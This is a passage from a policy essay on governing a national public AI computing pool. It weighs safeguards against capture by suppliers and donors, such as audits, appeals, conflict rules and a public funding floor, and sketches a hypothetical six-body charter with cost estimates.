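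The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies the social effects of data and AI, compared public computing schemes around the world in 2024 and published *Computing Commons* in 2025. Its researchers worried that such schemes could strengthen the large suppliers they buy from. They wanted governments to attach public-interest conditions to the computing time and give the public more say over its use. *Public AI*, a 2025 white paper from the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, described AI systems as more or less public depending partly on who controls them. By that measure, a pool that runs mainly on donated credits is only partly public, even if civil servants hold every board seat.

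The weakness of public participation is that citizens would have the most influence over a pool's broad aims, where companies' interests are easiest to see. Citizens can reasonably judge whether a pool should put medical research before chip design, but few could tell that giving readiness 60 percent of the weight in scoring helps a particular start-up.

### When each check has worked

California's attorney general could help stop the sale of .org because he had legal power over ICANN and the sale was a single decision that had been public for months. A pool makes a few decisions of that kind, such as a large purchase, an agreement with a donor or the choice of an operator. It also makes hundreds of awards a year, too many for an outside official to follow one by one. If the ministry that runs the pool is also the only authority over it, nobody outside the ministry can block its decisions.

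Appeals need to be decided while the remedy is still useful. Namecheap waited almost three years for its ruling against ICANN, but an allocation in the NAIRR pilot lasts one year. The proposed American procurement rules offer a more useful timetable. According to the law firm Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two*, agencies would aim to decide bidders' complaints within 35 days, compared with more than 100 days for a typical case at the Government Accountability Office. A bidder who asked for a review above the official who made the award could also receive an edited copy of the evaluation of its own bid and add new complaints after reading it. Rejected applicants for computing time need the same rights, because they cannot dispute their scores without seeing them.

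Delay is especially harmful to a pool. If a complaint holds up the purchase of 4,000 processors for 35 days, researchers lose 3.36 million processor-hours, or about 67 awards of 50,000 hours. Over 100 days, they would lose 9.6 million. A complaint about an award is simpler to handle, since the pool can let the winner start and give a successful appellant other hours.

Re-tendering requires capable rivals and a way to move users to the new supplier. NSF had both when it replaced the NSFNET backbone, although it first extended the old agreement. Incumbents have a strong incentive to ask for such extensions. Schwabe reports that, under the proposed rules, incumbents should not use hopeless complaints to disrupt a handover or prolong their contracts. A pool can probably find a new operator every five years, and the 24-month review of the American pool gives NSF an earlier chance to act. Changing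 chips is harder because researchers have to rewrite and retune their programs.

The table sets each check against the condition that made it work, or whose absence made it fail.

| Check | Earlier experience | Condition | Would a national pool meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate bodies for rules, awards and machines | Broke down on NSFNET, where one person chaired both sides of a deal | Nobody holds posts on two sides | Yes for rules and awards; only partly for matching, which needs providers' engineers |
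| Organisational conflict rules | Long established in US federal contracts | A contract to attach them to, and officials who can judge a specification | Yes for purchases; for gifts, only if the charter adds them |
| Floor of public funding | Supported synchrotrons; missing at National LambdaRail | A legislature that pays every year | EuroHPC's supercomputers largely do; the NAIRR pilot does not |
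| Published decisions | Named votes let researchers detect bias among FDA advisers | Records made at the time, including refusals | Yes, at little cost |
| Independent audit | Exposed rule-breaking at Canada's clean-technology fund, but late | Minutes, and a legal right to read them | Yes, if records start with the first round |
| Appeals | Namecheap won a ruling but little else | A remedy that still matters when the case ends | Only with quick decisions and hours in reserve |
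| Outside authority able to block | The .org sale | Legal power and advance notice of a single decision | Yes for large purchases and donor agreements; not for every award |
| Re-tendering | NSFNET's successor networks | Capable rivals and movable users | Yes for the operator; harder for chips |
| Users free to leave | Makers can amend and republish a standard | Somewhere else to go | Rarely, since most laboratories cannot pay cloud prices |
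| Open membership | IETF lotteries; exploited in the vote on plastic conduit | Many independent members and a limit per employer | Partly, if users join as individuals |

The hardest conditions for a pool to meet are the two that depend on outsiders' choices, that users can leave and that anyone can join. Its designers can require records, separate bodies and an inspector in its charter, but they cannot give a chemistry department a second source of free GPUs.

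### A charter for 10,000 processors

Suppose the science ministry's invented pool grows from 2,000 processors to 10,000, and the ministry replaces the old board with a new charter. The pool now has about 87.6 million processor-hours a year to share out, if every machine runs all the time. The charter creates six bodies:

- The Council has 11 seats and sets the priorities, the rules on who may apply, the scoring weights and the purchasing plan. The ministry appoints five members, project leaders elect four, and public-interest groups nominate two. Nobody may serve while working for, advising or owning shares in a supplier or donor.
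- The Awards Panel has 48 scientists, who score and rank proposals in small groups. The Council cannot change a ranking. It can send one back once, with published reasons.
- The Allocation Office has six public employees, who match approved projects to machines. Providers' engineers tell them whether a program will run on a machine and when there is space, but have no vote.
- The Operator runs the machines under a five-year contract, which the ministry then puts out to tender again. It cannot extend the contract by more than six months.
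- The Inspector serves a single seven-year term. The legislature appoints and pays her, so neither the ministry nor the pool can cut her budget. She can read every record, and can block a large purchase or a donor agreement if she publishes her reasons. The pool can challenge her in court.
- The Appeals Panel has three scientists from foreign computing centres, who decide complaints about awards within 35 days.

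Any company can join a Suppliers' Forum, which has no powers. The Council sends the Forum written questions and publishes the answers, so a chip maker can explain why a design will run slowly and its rivals can disagree in public.

At least 7,000 of the processors must be publicly owned. Donors may supply the other 3,000, with a limit of 1,000 each. The pool promises donated hours to a project only after the donor has handed over the whole year's supply, so a company that leaves can shrink the next round but cannot stop work already under way. If a donor supplying the full 1,000 left, the pool would lose a tenth of its capacity. Renting the same capacity at Amazon's late-2025 price for reserved machines would cost about $34 million a year. The legislature would have to decide whether independence from the donor was worth that much.

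The Council must fix the weights a year ahead and record who proposed them. Members' laboratories and companies may take the basic allocation that everybody gets, but they may not win a large award in any round until the member has left the Council and had no part in setting that round's weights. The part-owner of the robotics start-up could therefore sit on the Council and argue for a 60 percent weight on merit, but her company could not win 50,000 hours under that weight, so she may well decline the seat.

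The charter treats the chip maker differently depending on how the company gives advice. If it answers questions in the Suppliers' Forum alongside its rivals, it can bid for the next 4,000 processors. If the Council pays it alone to write the specification, it must stay out of that purchase, and of any repairs or extensions to those machines, until the pool retires them. Restrictions under the Federal Acquisition Regulation vary in a similar way. They may end when the agency awards the first production contract, or last for the life of a system if the firm directed its engineering, but each must have a definite end.

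A cloud company that declines to host an approved project must tell the Inspector why, and she publishes a yearly count of refusals by provider and reason. The Allocation Office then moves the project to a public machine if a suitable one exists. This protects most projects, but not one that tests a closed chatbot's advice on drug doses, because the Inspector cannot make the company provide the model. She can only publish the refusal, which may push the company to reverse its decision or to leave the pool.

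The Appeals Panel has a reserve of 1 percent of the pool, or 876,000 processor-hours a year, enough for about 17 awards of 50,000 hours each. Short projects that can stop at any time use the reserve until a successful appellant needs it, so the machines don't sit idle. If the panel upheld far more than 17 appeals in a year, it would run out of hours, and the Inspector would know that something was badly wrong with the reviews.

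The ministry still appoints the largest group on the Council, and a minister who wanted to help a national company could choose five people who agreed. The four members elected by users might also favour whatever suits established laboratories. With both public-interest members they would have six of the 11 votes, enough to pass a rule, and they could also make a deal with the ministry's five. The Inspector is most likely to stop such a deal when it involves a purchase or a gift, and least likely when it changes priorities, because reasonable people disagree about priorities and there is no single transaction to block.

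### What the checks would cost

Records and inspection would cost little compared with the machines. At the same reserved price, renting 10,000 processors would cost about $344 million a year. A $2 million Inspector's office would equal about 0.6 percent of that. Writing reasons for 500 refused proposals, at an hour each, would take one person about three months.

Slower decisions could do much more harm. If the Inspector first looked at a purchase of 4,000 processors when the pool was ready to sign, a 30-day review would mean researchers lost 2.88 million processor-hours. She should therefore read the draft specification and the list of advisers while the tender is being prepared, when her questions would not delay anyone. Fixing weights a year ahead has a less visible drawback, because the Council could not respond quickly to a pandemic or a new method. A small emergency allocation would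 help, but whoever controlled it would have the same discretion that the charter took away from everyone else.

Nobody knows how many donors would refuse these terms. A company that gives credits mainly to win future customers could accept them, since its product would still reach the laboratories. A company that wants to see research early or influence the pool's priorities would probably leave. If the pool lost half of its donated processors, its computing time would fall by 15 percent, or about 13 million hours a year. That is a large loss to accept to prevent a bias that no computing pool has yet measured. A ministry might reasonably start with disclosure and the public floor, and tighten the terms on donors only if it found a problem in the records.

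The charter would also discourage useful people from serving. Researchers with large projects under way would hesitate to join the Council and give up their chance of a large award, so the Council might fill with people who no longer use the machines. Li's study of NIH reviewers gives some idea of the loss when a body stops using its best-informed judges, though her reviewers were choosing projects and the Council would be choosing rules. Firms would also have less reason to advise, because the company that knows most about the next generation of chips usually wants to sell them. The American regulation makes an exception for firms that develop new equipment for the government, allowing them to go on to supply it. Its drafters considered such a firm's advantage over its rivals unavoidable and not unfair. A pool that paid a company to design a new kind of machine would have to make the same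 exception or find another company willing to build it.
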